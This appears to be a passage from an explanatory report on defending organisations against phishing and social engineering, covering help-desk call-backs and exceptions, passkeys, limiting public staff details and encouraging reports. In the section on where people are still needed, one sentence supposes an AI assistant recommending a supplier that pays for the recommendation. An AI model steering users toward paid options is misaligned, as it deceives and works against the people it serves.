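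Help desks need rules because they can give an attacker access without involving the account's owner. The attacker calls, claims to be an employee with a new phone, and asks for a password reset. Questions about a date of birth or a manager's name do little to stop someone who has researched the employee. A stronger check is to call the employee back on the number on file, or to have the manager confirm the request in person.

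Attackers can get around all of these rules by asking for an exception. They might say that the director is on a plane and can't take a call, that the payment is due within the hour, or that the employee has lost the phone the help desk wants to ring. Such things do happen, so most organisations allow exceptions. Suppose a help-desk worker grants an improper exception on 2% of calls. An attacker who makes 50 calls then has a 64% chance of getting at least one, unless somebody notices the pattern. At the 39 cents per attempt implied by the ViKing experiment, those calls would cost about $20.

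An exception procedure therefore has to be as strict as the rule it replaces. A company might let a clerk skip the call-back only if a named senior colleague takes responsibility after speaking to the supplier. The company also has to accept that some payments will be late, and managers have to support a clerk who delays a payment by following the rule.

### Logins that don't work on a fake site

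Many services ask for more than a password. The OECD lists three kinds of evidence that a login can use: something the user knows, such as a password; something the user has, such as a phone; and something about the user's body, such as a fingerprint. Requiring more than one kind stops an attacker who has only the password. It doesn't necessarily stop phishing, because a person who types her password into a fake page can also type in the code from her phone. The attacker can then enter both on the real site before the code expires.

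Passkeys and hardware security keys remove this weakness. When an employee registers one, her device creates a secret tied to that website's address. At each login, the browser checks the address, and the device uses the secret to answer a challenge from the site without revealing the secret. On a fake site the address is different, so the device has no valid answer. The employee can't read the secret to a caller either, because she never sees it.

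About a quarter of the staff in the first hospital test tried to log in on the fake page. If a key had been the only way into their accounts, none of those attempts would have given an attacker a usable login, whether or not the person suspected anything. The design of the login provides this protection, however convincing the email is.

A key protects an account only if an attacker can't get in without it. He can ask the user for her password if the real site accepts one as a backup, or call the help desk if it registers new keys over the phone. A key also can't stop someone from approving a false invoice, reading out a confidential document or installing software that lets a stranger control her computer after she has logged in. Employers that introduce keys therefore need to remove the weaker logins and tighten account recovery at the same time.

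### Less public information

Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting the public information that attackers can link to an email address. This defence does not require the recipient to do anything when a phishing email arrives. They cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that personalised phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches.

Their own experiment gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. If the university in Braunschweig could hide all public information about its staff and nothing else changed, an attacker who emailed everyone would lose the extra clicks from personalisation, about 36% of the total. This estimate is generous because the personalised emails also used different stories.

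Removing only some of the workplace details would achieve less. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, each additional level of workplace detail increased by 28% the odds that people said they would click. At the highest level, 43% said they would, and removing one level would reduce that share to about 37%. The level that names a co-worker and a shared project seems most worth removing, and an employer could remove it by taking project teams off its public website.

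Universities and hospitals need people to find their staff, though, and researchers want others to read their work. Employees can delete their own posts, but not their colleagues' posts or data that criminals have already stolen. An attacker who can't find any details can also ask for them in a harmless-looking first message.

### Where people are still needed

Employers can't write a rule for every request. A caller who says he is a new colleague might ask who handles a certain client, or an AI assistant might recommend a supplier that pays for the recommendation. Neither asks the employee for a password or a payment, so login keys and call-backs don't apply, and only the person in the conversation can notice that something is wrong.

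People can also protect their colleagues by reporting phishing, at least when many of them get the same email. At Walmart, more than twice as many employees reported the simulated phishing as clicked on it.

A prompt report is useful even after someone has complied, since the security team can lock the account or the bank may be able to stop the payment. In *Phishing in Organizations*, only 6% of those who took a dangerous action without seeing a training page immediately reported the email. Fear and embarrassment may discourage such reports. Of the 530 hospital staff who tried to log in on a fake page and then answered a survey, 60% said they felt at least moderately scared and 41% at least moderately ashamed. An employer that punishes people for clicking gives them another reason not to report it.
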